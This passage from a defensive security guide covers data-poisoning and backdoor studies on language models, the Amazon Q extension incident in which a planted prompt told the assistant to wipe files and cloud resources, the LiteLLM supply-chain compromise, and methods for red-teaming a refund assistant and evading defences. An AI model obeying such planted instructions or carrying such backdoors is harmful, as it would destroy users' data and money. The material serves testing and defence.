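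However, 0.1% of the data was about half a million documents. The researchers tested smaller amounts only with a different trigger, a rare string of symbols, which worked on 10.5% of requests at 0.1%. With 2,500 documents, that trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. A harmful action may therefore need far more than 250 documents, though the effect of a smaller number with the file-path trigger is unknown.

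Clean data can also matter more than the 2025 study suggests. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to answer "Michael" in German. With 100,000 clean examples, about 500 poisoned ones were enough but 400 were not. This minimum seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. Adding clean examples weakened the attack once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

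Larger models don't seem to be safer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares backdoor attacks on adapters, small add-on files that customise a model. Attacking a model with 7 billion weights took fewer poisoned examples than attacking one with 1.5 billion.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, an attacker inserted a prompt into the extension telling the assistant to restore the user's computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had left an access token with excessive permissions in its build configuration, according to its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically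 included that code in version 1.84.0.

The person who claimed responsibility said they submitted their change on 13 July, and AWS released the new version on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Reports disagree about when AWS found out. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that AWS seems to have removed the prompt on 18 July, but Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the discovery to 23 July. Detection therefore took between one and six days from the release.

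A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and AWS said the attack affected no customer resources. Programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times in total, so the attack could have done much more harm without the error.

### LiteLLM and Telnyx, March 2026

Attackers got into LiteLLM, a Python library that lets an application use models from many providers, through a security tool. LiteLLM checked its releases with the vulnerability scanner Trivy but did not specify which version to use. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP distributed a version of Trivy that stole credentials, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that the scanner ran in the same environment as the permanent keys for publishing releases.

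On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Both searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. One version contained a .pth file that Python ran every time it started, whether or not a program used LiteLLM (Schneier, 2026, *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*). Model weight files can also end in .pth, but this file was unrelated to any model.

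A user, Callum McMahon, reported the malware to PyPI after using Claude to help confirm it, according to Willison (2026). PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but after 2 hours 32 minutes according to the security firm lilMONSTER's summary of PyPI's own report. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the library during a window of more than five hours to check their systems, and this longer window is the safer one to use.

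The harm is harder to measure. lilMONSTER reports over 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx packages combined, but one organisation can download a package many times. In August, Corgea (2026) described estimates that the malicious LiteLLM versions had exposed about 434,000 automated build pipelines at more than 2,500 organisations. It cautions that LiteLLM was not proven to be the cause in every case.

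Attackers released two malicious versions of Telnyx, a communications library, on 27 March. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links them to the same campaign, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both compromises to a token exposed through Trivy. The Telnyx malware also stole credentials, and lilMONSTER puts the time to quarantine at 3 hours 42 minutes.

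None of these attackers poisoned a model's training data. If the refund assistant's software had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM, the attackers could have stolen the assistant's password for the order database.

### Controls and the evidence they leave

| Control | Evidence for later reporting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records, which show where data and files came from and who changed them | A dated history of each training set and model | False data from a legitimate source, such as a fraudster's own purchases |
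| Signing, which lets a user check who released a file and whether anyone has altered it | The result of each signature check | Malicious code that the supplier releases by mistake |
| Safe file formats | A list of model files with their formats, and a test showing that the server rejects others | A backdoor in the weights |
| Scanning | Dated reports that name the scanner and its version | New malware and many backdoors |
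| A bill of materials, which lists every component and its version | An inventory for each release | Whether a listed component is safe |
| Holding back new data and software | Comparisons of the old and new models, and dates of approval | Slow poisoning, or malware that nobody finds during the wait |
| A supplier contract that requires notice of model changes | Dated notices, matched to the retailer's own tests | Changes that the supplier hides or doesn't know about |

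Signing could have helped LiteLLM's users, because the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. They couldn't have produced a valid signature unless they had also stolen the signing key, so that key should be stored separately from the publishing keys. Signing would not have exposed the Amazon Q attack, because AWS released the malicious code itself and the signature would have been valid.

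Scanning a model for backdoors is much less reliable than checking a signature. The audit method in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) identified the poisoned task in only 53 to 56 of 108 poisoned models, depending on the run, and flagged one of 30 clean models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) presents a scanner as a way to pick out models for closer inspection and doesn't claim that it can certify a model as clean. The retailer likewise shouldn't report a clean scan as proof that a model has no backdoor.

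A bill of materials would let the retailer find out quickly whether it had run a malicious version of LiteLLM. The inventory has to include packages that other packages install, because LiteLLM reached some users that way. Schneier lists bills of materials, signing and records of how software was built among the "really boring things" that organisations have to do.

Fixing the version of each package prevents unexpected updates. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of its software, was unaffected by the attack because it used fixed versions. Dholakia and Jaff also plan to wait before adopting new versions of the packages they depend on. A seven-day wait would have kept out the malicious releases of Amazon Q, LiteLLM and Telnyx. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so the retailer would need a way to make exceptions.

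For the card-fraud model, the retailer can keep new payments out of the training data until most chargebacks have had time to arrive. It can then train one model with the new records and one without, and compare their decisions on payments that staff have investigated by hand. If only the model trained with the new records approves payments with a certain delivery note, someone should look at the purchases behind the change. Limiting how many training records can come from one card or address would also make the fraudster's 11 purchases harder to arrange. The drawback is that the model will take longer to learn about new kinds of fraud.

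The retailer can't inspect the refund assistant's training data or weights, so it depends on the provider for most of this evidence. Its contract should require the provider to give notice before changing the model, so that the retailer can repeat its tests, and to report any compromise promptly. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect, which works even when the trigger is unknown. The refund tool's limits already do this for payments.

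## How to decide which attacks come first

The retailer's threat model has seven entries for the refund assistant alone, and the fraud model and the suppliers add more. The security team can't test or fix everything at once, so it has to rank the threats. Published evidence about real attacks is a useful start, but it is incomplete and none of it describes this retailer. The team also has to estimate how often someone will try each attack, how often it will work, and how much a successful attack will cost.

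### OWASP's ranking for 2026

In August 2026, OWASP released a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. In this one, a vote by practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking and records of real incidents counted for the other 25%. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that classifiers then sorted the 6,639 with enough detail. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands" of incidents, but Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which quotes the full document, gives the same two totals.

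| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Text, images or audio that make a model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching someone who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | More tools, permissions or freedom than the job needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, data or software from outside |
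| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with what a model learns from |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Requests that use up computing time or money |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong output that people or other software believe |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | Leaks of instructions, tool descriptions and other text that users don't normally see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the search that finds documents for a model |
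| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software that acts on a model's output without checking it |

Misinformation rose because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters had put it near the bottom. Unbounded consumption rose furthest, which Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes to practitioners worrying more about cost. A risk can fall in the ranking without shrinking. Improper output handling dropped five places even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the risks above it had become more urgent.

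Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, weighting the vote 75% and incidents 25%, prompt injection would have scored 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so it would have scored about 2 and come first. OWASP presumably combined scores rather than ranks, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. Another equally reasonable method could have changed the order, so a team shouldn't attach much weight to a difference of one or two places.

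The list covers a model that is one component of an application. OWASP has a separate top ten for agents, first published in December 2025, which covers models that can call tools and trigger events. Both lists apply to the refund assistant, but neither applies to the card-fraud model.

### Why prompt injection produces so few incidents

OWASP's explanation is a "defense effect" in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. If that is right, companies should be blocking many attempts, which they could check in their own logs but not in a database of successful attacks and known flaws.

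There are two reasons to doubt that defences alone explain why so few injection incidents are reported. First, companies also spend heavily on stopping phishing, yet phishing still produces many reported incidents. Second, defences against injection are uneven. Attackers nearly always beat Nemotron in Gray Swan's tests, so applications built on a model that weak should be producing plenty of incidents, unless attackers are ignoring those applications or nobody is noticing the attacks.

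Victims could easily miss an attack. EchoLeak worked without the user clicking anything, and a wrongful refund looks the same in the retailer's accounts as a legitimate one. If staff don't read the email behind the refund, they will never record it as an attack.

The choice of databases may also have lowered the count. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use. A customer who tricks the refund assistant hasn't revealed such a flaw, and the retailer has little reason to publicise its loss. A chatbot's false answer is easier to spot, and the person who received it can post it online.

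The way incidents are classified could also affect the counts. EchoLeak began with prompt injection and ended with a leak of confidential data, so a classifier that had to choose one category might have put it under disclosure. SC Media reports that OWASP itself emphasises how much the risks overlap. OWASP also left out 1,075 incidents, or 14% of the total, for lack of detail. These might include a disproportionate number of injections, because victims often don't know how an attacker got in.

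Practitioners may also overrate the threat. Most published attacks on agents were demonstrations by researchers. Security companies that sell defences sponsor the OWASP project, though that doesn't show that anyone voted dishonestly. People who work on a problem every day may well think it is more common than it is.

Under-detection and reporting bias seem the most likely explanations, because both follow from how these attacks work and what the databases collect. The defence effect probably contributes in widely used products with large security teams. The incident data can't show how much each explanation matters, or rule out that the threat is overrated. The retailer doesn't need to settle this, because it knows that its own assistant reads strangers' emails and can pay out money, and it can test how often hostile emails succeed.

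The same data can also mislead people about cost. Mend.io, a software-security company, argues in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures involve no attacker, only a model that was wrong and a person or system that relied on its output. The published figures count incidents but don't add up losses, so they don't show which failures cost the most. They also leave out the number of applications in use, which is needed to estimate the chance of an incident at one company.

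Incident records are more useful as a source of examples. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public online index, has more than 7,000 filterable entries, each matched to OWASP's categories and to MITRE ATLAS. The retailer could look up incidents involving customer-service agents to see what attackers were after and add anything missing to its threat model.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reach a public database. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners about attacks on their machine learning systems and about the attacks that worried them. They found nothing in the sample that predicted which organisations had faced threats. Organisations that had faced them, or expected to, had more defences in place. Respondents' concerns included unreliable decisions, leaks of business information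 and bias introduced into models. Their prior knowledge of machine learning security also affected how they saw the threat, so a team that ranks attacks by how much they worry its staff will partly be measuring what the staff already know about the subject.

The same group's 2023 survey covered the six attacks that researchers study most, and found that research often assumes attackers have too much access. Each attack was possible against some respondents' systems, but only 4.1% of respondents reported the access needed for white-box evasion. The retailer can use this kind of evidence to lower its estimate of how many people could try an attack. It can't treat 4.1% as the chance of being attacked, because an attacker with access may have no reason to use it.

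Both surveys are old. Grosse and colleagues posted the first months before ChatGPT came out, and the second excluded people who worked only with tools like it. OWASP's vote is much more recent, but it measured which risks practitioners considered most serious, not what had happened to their own systems.

### Laboratory results and observed attacks

MITRE ATLAS gives each of its techniques a maturity level, which helps a team distinguish attacks that criminals have used from attacks that only researchers have tried:

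- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) or another researcher has made it work on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By these definitions, EchoLeak was a demonstration, while the people who wore masks to claim unemployment benefits through ID.me carried out realised attacks.

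A maturity level describes a technique in general, and a single incident anywhere is enough to put the technique at the top level. The level doesn't show how often attackers use the technique or whether it would work on the refund assistant. It can also rise suddenly if criminals copy a published demonstration. The retailer could therefore use maturity to set the lower end of its estimate of attempts per year. That figure may be zero for a technique that is only feasible, but zero is too low if criminals already use the technique against similar companies.

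### Estimating losses as ranges

For an attack that people try repeatedly, the basic calculation is:

> average yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

For a rare event, the team can replace the first two terms with the chance that it happens in a given year. The team should write down a low and a high value for each term, and the reason for each value, because a single figure would look more certain than it is.

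Some of these values can come from the retailer's own records. Suppose staff read 400 randomly chosen emails from one month and find one attempt to trick the assistant. At that rate, the month's 20,000 emails would include about 50 attempts, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 280. Reading more emails would narrow the range. The chance that an attempt succeeds is a guess until the team measures it in tests.

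The estimate of attempts should account for the attacker's effort. If 1% to 5% of hostile emails succeed, a dishonest customer needs 20 to 100 emails on average for each refund. At two minutes per email, that is between 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes of work for £100, which some people would find worthwhile. A limit on emails per sender would spread the work over several days, and more people would give up. Reducing the final figure again because the attack is tedious would count the same effort twice.

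Some attacks cost the attacker almost nothing. OWASP now describes unbounded consumption as one of them, because a cheap request can trigger very expensive computation. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations.

### Three threats compared

The retailer's invented estimates for three threats are below. The last column shows the loss in a bad year, using the highest values.

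| Threat | Estimates | Average yearly loss | Loss in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud through the assistant | 10 to 200 attempts a month, 1% to 5% success, £100 each time | £120 to £12,000 | £12,000 |
| Leak of customer records | 0.5% to 2% chance a year, £0.5m to £2m if it happens | £2,500 to £40,000 | £2m |
| Evasion of the card-fraud model | Detection falls by 2 to 10 percentage points on £2m of attempted fraud | £40,000 to £200,000 | £200,000 |

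The lower figure for refund fraud is 10 × 12 × 1% × £100, and the higher is 200 × 12 × 5% × £100. The evasion loss is in addition to the £200,000 of fraud that already gets past the model each year.

Evasion ranks first by average loss, and its lowest estimate equals the leak's highest. The leak probably comes second, but its range overlaps with that of refund fraud between £2,500 and £12,000, so the team can't be sure of that order. It's reasonable to treat the leak and refund fraud as tied until better information arrives.

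The threat with the highest average loss for the retailer is an attack on a predictive model. OWASP's list doesn't cover that attack and would have led the retailer to start with prompt injection instead.

### The trouble with coloured risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix instead. They rate each risk for likelihood and severity, then read off a colour. A simple matrix for the retailer might look like this:

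| Chance in a year | Under £10,000 | £10,000 to £250,000 | Over £250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Amber | Red | Red |
| 10% to 50% | Green | Amber | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Amber |

Refund fraud is amber because a wrongful refund of £100 is likely in any year. The leak is also amber because it is unlikely but expensive. Yet the leak's average yearly loss could be £40,000, more than 300 times the £120 from refund fraud. Evasion is red if the team enters the loss for the whole year but amber if it enters a single £150 payment, so two people could agree on every fact about the threat and still give it different colours.

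*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that these faults are mathematical and that more careful scoring can't remove them entirely. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In the retailer's matrix, an 11% chance of losing £260,000 is red and a 9% chance of losing £2m is amber, although the second's average loss is more than six times as high (£180,000 against £28,600).

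Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent risks tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Security threats often follow this pattern, as the refund fraud and the leak do. A matrix can still help start a discussion, and a board may be used to seeing one. The retailer should put the ranges beside the colours and use the ranges to decide the order.

### What could change the order

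Losses from refund fraud would reach £40,000, the lowest estimate for evasion, if 400 attempts succeeded in a year. At 200 attempts a month, that is a success rate of about 17%. This is above the retailer's range, but published tests have found much higher rates for some models, so the first test of the assistant could change the ranking.

The estimates also treat the number of attempts and the success rate as independent, but they may rise together. If a customer finds an email that works and posts it online, more people will try it and more of them will succeed. A thousand attempts a month with a 30% success rate would cost £30,000 a month. The total loss would then depend mostly on how long the retailer took to notice. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he would rather detect failures quickly and adapt than keep adding approval steps. The retailer could cheaply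 set a daily limit on refunds and an alert for sudden increases.

The leak's average loss accounts for the small chance that a leak happens at all, but the evasion estimate assumes that fraudsters do find a way past the model. If there were only a 10% chance of that in a year, the average evasion loss would be £4,000 to £20,000, which lies entirely within the leak's range. The assumption is fair here because splitting a payment takes no skill, and Apruzzese and colleagues found that real attackers favour such simple tricks. For a more complicated evasion, the estimate would need to be reduced to reflect the chance that fraudsters never find it.

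### Why a rare large loss may come first

The leak costs the retailer nothing in at least 98% of years and £0.5m or more in the others, so no single year will match the average of £2,500 to £40,000. If the yearly chance stays the same, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is between about 5% and 18%.

A company can usually absorb a loss of £200,000 spread over twelve months, and it has time to change the fraud model as the losses build up. A £2m loss from a leak arrives all at once, and it could close the business if the retailer had only £1m in reserve. Savings on fraud in other years wouldn't help. Customers would also suffer harm that doesn't appear in the retailer's accounts, such as fraud by criminals who bought their details.

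Average loss is still the right guide for losses that the retailer can afford many times over. For larger ones, the board should set a limit, such as £500,000 from a single event, and have the team deal first with any threat that could exceed it, even if its average loss is low. With that limit, the leak would move ahead of evasion. The board should also set a minimum probability, or the team will spend its time on disasters that are barely possible.

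The retailer also doesn't necessarily have to address the threats in ranked order, because some controls are much easier to put in place than others. For example, restricting the assistant to one customer's order at a time is quick and would greatly limit any leak through it. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he recommends this kind of restriction because a team can enforce permissions strictly even when it can't predict what the model will do. Improving the fraud model takes longer and may turn away honest customers, so the retailer could reasonably finish the restriction first even if evasion costs it more on average.

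## How to design and run robustness tests

The retailer's ranking of threats depends partly on guesses, such as the estimate that 1% to 5% of hostile emails will result in a refund. A test can measure that rate. The team should settle the whole test plan, not just the acceptance criterion, before anyone sends a hostile email.

### From a row of the threat model to a test

In the first row of the refund assistant's threat model, a dishonest customer writes instructions to the model in an email. The test for this row is to send such emails and count the wrongful refunds. Two competent testers could get very different results from this description if one sent ten well-known prompts and the other spent a week rewording a single email. A full plan makes this less likely. The figures below are invented.

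| Part of the plan | What the retailer writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The current refund assistant resists emails that tell it to pay a refund the returns policy rules out |
| System | The provider's model, the retailer's instructions and software, the refund tool with its £100 limit, and a copy of the order database |
| Attacker's knowledge | How every part of the assistant works, but no passwords |
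| Attacker's access | One email account and one past order; the attacker sees the replies and whether money arrives |
| Budget | 100 emails in each of 50 cases |
| Attempt | One email to a fresh copy of the system, followed until the assistant has replied and the refund tool has finished |
| Success | The refund tool pays, although it refuses the same request without the instructions |
| Acceptance criterion | Wrongful refunds in at most 2 of the 50 cases, and correct handling of at least 95% of 200 genuine requests |

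The tester may then know more than a customer with an email account would. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends giving testers this much knowledge because a team can't expect the workings of a defence to stay secret. The test can still treat a password as secret, because the retailer can replace it if it leaks.

A hundred emails at two minutes each take 3 hours 20 minutes, which is the top of the retailer's estimate for the work behind one refund. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, allows its attacker 200 tries per case and counts a try as one hostile text and one complete run of the agent, much as the retailer's plan does. Each try in the retailer's plan starts afresh, so the retailer needs a separate test for customers who build up a false story over several emails.

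The plan also has to specify what the tester does after a success. Otherwise, a tester who finds a wording that works could send it another 50 times and report a high success rate, or stop and report a low one. In this test, the tester stops and counts the case as one success. Because customers can copy each other, the tester then tries the same email in the other 49 cases and counts any refunds there too.

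The test needs a control because a customer may get £80 just by lying about a broken coffee machine. The tester should also send each request with the instructions to the model removed. If both versions get the refund, the retailer has a problem with its returns policy rather than with prompt injection. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, pairs each attack with a clean version of the same task. It also gives every defence the same attack budget, as the retailer should when comparing two providers.

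### Gradient attacks and attack suites

The card-fraud model needs a different kind of test, in which the tester deliberately looks for failures, as an attacker would. Trying random variations of a payment would find few weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion, where a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

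A tester who holds the model itself would usually start with projected gradient descent, the standard form of the step-by-step gradient attack described earlier. Each step is:

> xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α × g)

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, g is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and α is the step size. The projection P moves the result back to the nearest input the test rules allow. For the fraud model, P should also keep the device value at 0 or 1 and the amount above zero.

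The search can get stuck, so Carlini and colleagues suggest starting it from at least ten random points. They also see little reason to stop at 100 steps, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

A single attack may still fail for reasons unrelated to how robust the model is. AutoAttack runs four attacks that the tester doesn't have to tune. Two follow gradients of different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and one searches at random without gradients. An input counts as robust only if it survives all four. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had claimed in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

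A fixed suite goes out of date, though. Talluri also cites a later attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A good AutoAttack score is therefore a minimum requirement for an image classifier, and the tester should add at least one attack aimed at that classifier's own defence.

### Query-only attacks and realistic changes

Many fraud models consist of decision trees, whose scores change in jumps, so gradient attacks don't work on them directly. The tester can instead query the model and use only the scores or decisions it returns. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such attacks on image models could easily require more than 100,000 queries, while Vassilev and colleagues report that more recent methods need fewer than 1,000. A fraudster with a handful of stolen cards can't make even 1,000 attempts. The retailer should run one test with a realistic limit, such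 as 30 payments, and another without a limit to see how much of the model's apparent strength comes from the limit.

For the retailer's claim that the model will stop at least 90% of attempted fraud by value, a test with realistic changes matters more than either kind of search. The tester can take confirmed frauds that the model never trained on and work out what each fraudster could have done instead:

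1. Split the purchase into between two and ten payments.
2. Spread the payments over hours or days, and send the goods to different addresses.
3. Discard any version that the fraudster couldn't carry out or that wouldn't pay.
4. Put the remaining versions through the whole checkout, including the retailer's other rules and the threshold.
5. Keep the version that gets the most money through, and add up the pounds stopped and lost.

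The tester adds up the pounds lost because the claim is about value. If the checkout accepts four of six £150 payments, the fraudster has taken £600 of the £900 attempted. The test should also include genuine payments, because the claim limits how many of them the model may decline.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Suppose a developer adds code that rounds every fraud score to the nearest 10%. A small change to a payment now usually leaves the rounded score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves away from the £900 payment. The attack program therefore reports a success rate of 0%, but a fraudster can still make a £150 foreign payment from a known device, which scores 40% and goes through as before.

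Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident, for example when a defence adds random choices or a processing step that a computer can't differentiate. Talluri reports that even TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, hides gradients under some settings. The checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend compare attacks that should differ in strength:

| Check | Expected result | Warning sign |
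|---|---|---|
| Run an attack that doesn't use gradients | It succeeds less often than the gradient attack | It succeeds more often |
| Develop the attack on a similar, undefended model, then try it on the defended one | It succeeds less often than a direct attack | It succeeds more often |
| Replace one large step with many small ones | Success rises | Success falls |
| Allow larger changes | Success rises, and reaches 100% with no limit | Success falls, or levels off below 100% |
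| Double the number of steps | Success stays about the same | Success rises, so the first attack stopped too early |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes to each input | They succeed less often than the gradient attack | They find failures that the attack missed |
| Switch off the defence, or fix its random choices | The attack succeeds | The attack fails, so the attack itself is faulty |

Several of these checks would show that the gradient attack overstated the rounded fraud model's robustness. A search that uses only the model's decisions would soon find that foreign payments under about £225 get through from a known device, which the gradient attack missed. With no limit on changes to the payment, the gradient attack's success rate would still be 0%. That is impossible for a working attack, because anyone can turn the £900 payment into an ordinary £10 one.

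The tester should then repair the attack, in this case by using the score before rounding. With other defences, the tester can replace the step that disrupts the gradients with a smooth approximation when calculating them, or average the gradients over many of the defence's random choices. The tester should report results for each input separately, because an average can hide inputs on which only the supposedly weaker attack succeeds.

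Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences fail one or two. They also insist on fairness to the defender. If a team claims only that its model resists input changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model is worth reporting but doesn't refute the claim.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

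Attacks can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't rule out a better attack. Certification proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's decision on a particular input. The most widely used method for large models is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a limited share of the answers.

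If the leading answer has probability pA and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer is safe against any change shorter than:

> radius = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The radius is a straight-line distance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, which usually run from 0 to 1. Within this radius, an attacker could change one of them by 0.64 or all of them by about 0.012, roughly three of a screen's 256 brightness levels.

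The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented yet. But it applies only to the smoothed model and the inputs the tester certified. The smoothed model might also be wrong about a certified input, in which case the certificate means that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the radius. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, and notes that the guarantee is for additive changes. Rotating a picture slightly can change it by more than the radius, even though it looks almost the same.

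For the card-fraud model, the changes a radius covers depend on how the retailer scales its data. If one unit stood for £500, a radius of 0.64 would cover a £320 change in the payment amount. It wouldn't cover the fraudster's £750 cut to the amount, or the switch from a new device to a known one, which is a change of 1. Adding noise to the device value also makes little sense, because a device is either new or known.

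Certification takes a lot of computing because the tester has to estimate pA and pB from votes and use cautious values for both. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, 200 copies that all gave the same answer would support a radius of at most 0.91, and 10,000 would support at most 1.60. *LipNeXt* (2026) says certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image. It also argues that up to about 0.1% of certificates may be false, which is too many for security-critical uses. The paper promotes a rival method without this problem. For the retailer, one false certificate in a thousand would matter much less than the split payments that no certificate covers.

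*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best earlier method in its comparison classified and certified 69.8% of images correctly at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a radius of 3. These radii are sums of the changes to all the pixel values, so they aren't comparable with the 0.64 above. Models that hadn't trained on noisy images managed about 10%, no better than guessing. The paper's method reportedly certifies more images and is nearly ten times as fast.

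There is less evidence on data that resembles payments. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to measurements of network traffic and attacked the smoothed model. In every comparison, the model withstood the attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The gap is partly due to the attack figures excluding inputs that the model misclassified even before the attack. The attacks were also generated using a substitute model, and attacking the smoothed model directly might have narrowed the gap.

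### Testing a language-model application

Smoothing has no obvious equivalent for the refund assistant, because no one has a useful measure of the distance between two emails. Testers therefore have to attack the assistant and see whether the attacks succeed.

A fixed set of hostile prompts is the easiest test to run. AgentDojo, a widely used set for agents, has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. The retailer could run such a set every night and learn within hours if a provider's update had made the assistant more vulnerable. But developers can train on published prompts, and fixed prompts aren't adapted to the defence being tested. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025.

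In an automated search, a second language model writes a hostile text and revises it based on the target's response. Kurakin and colleagues used 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and a table of their best attempts. A search can try hundreds of variations overnight, but it may keep rewording the same trick, as the tools in the PIPETTE study did. Published tools can also be too weak, so a team that runs only those may underestimate the risk. The one reproducible open-source attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could find succeeded against an older Gemini model in only 2 of 80 cases. Their own method succeeded in 6, using no more than 25 queries per case.

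Human red teams are better than automated attacks at inventing new approaches, and they can draw on knowledge of the business. For example, a former customer-service worker might know that staff rarely question a refund for a missing parcel. But human testing is slow and expensive, and testers' skill varies widely.

All three methods can target either the model alone or the whole application, but the acceptance test should use the whole application. If the model calls the refund tool for £80 and the tool rejects the call because the order has already been refunded, the attack has failed, but a test of the model alone would record it as a success. Testing the model alone can also miss attacks that would work, because a model that resists instructions in a chat window may follow them when they arrive in an order record.

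*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much the software around a model can affect its robustness. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In another set-up, a filter written in ordinary code checked each answer before the user saw it, and nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A misleading reply from the refund assistant would be much harder for such a filter to catch than a known secret, which code can easily recognise.

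### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The most influential evidence for adaptive testing comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them. The defences fall into four groups:

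- Prompting: Spotlighting puts markers in the text to separate trusted from untrusted material, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that a computer has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach the model to resist examples of attacks.
- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect hostile text.
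- Secret checks: Data Sentinel tests whether the input stops a model from repeating a hidden key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

All four attacks followed the same cycle of proposing a text, scoring the result, keeping the best candidates and trying again. The first used gradients. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for texts that scored well. The third had a language model search for better texts, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

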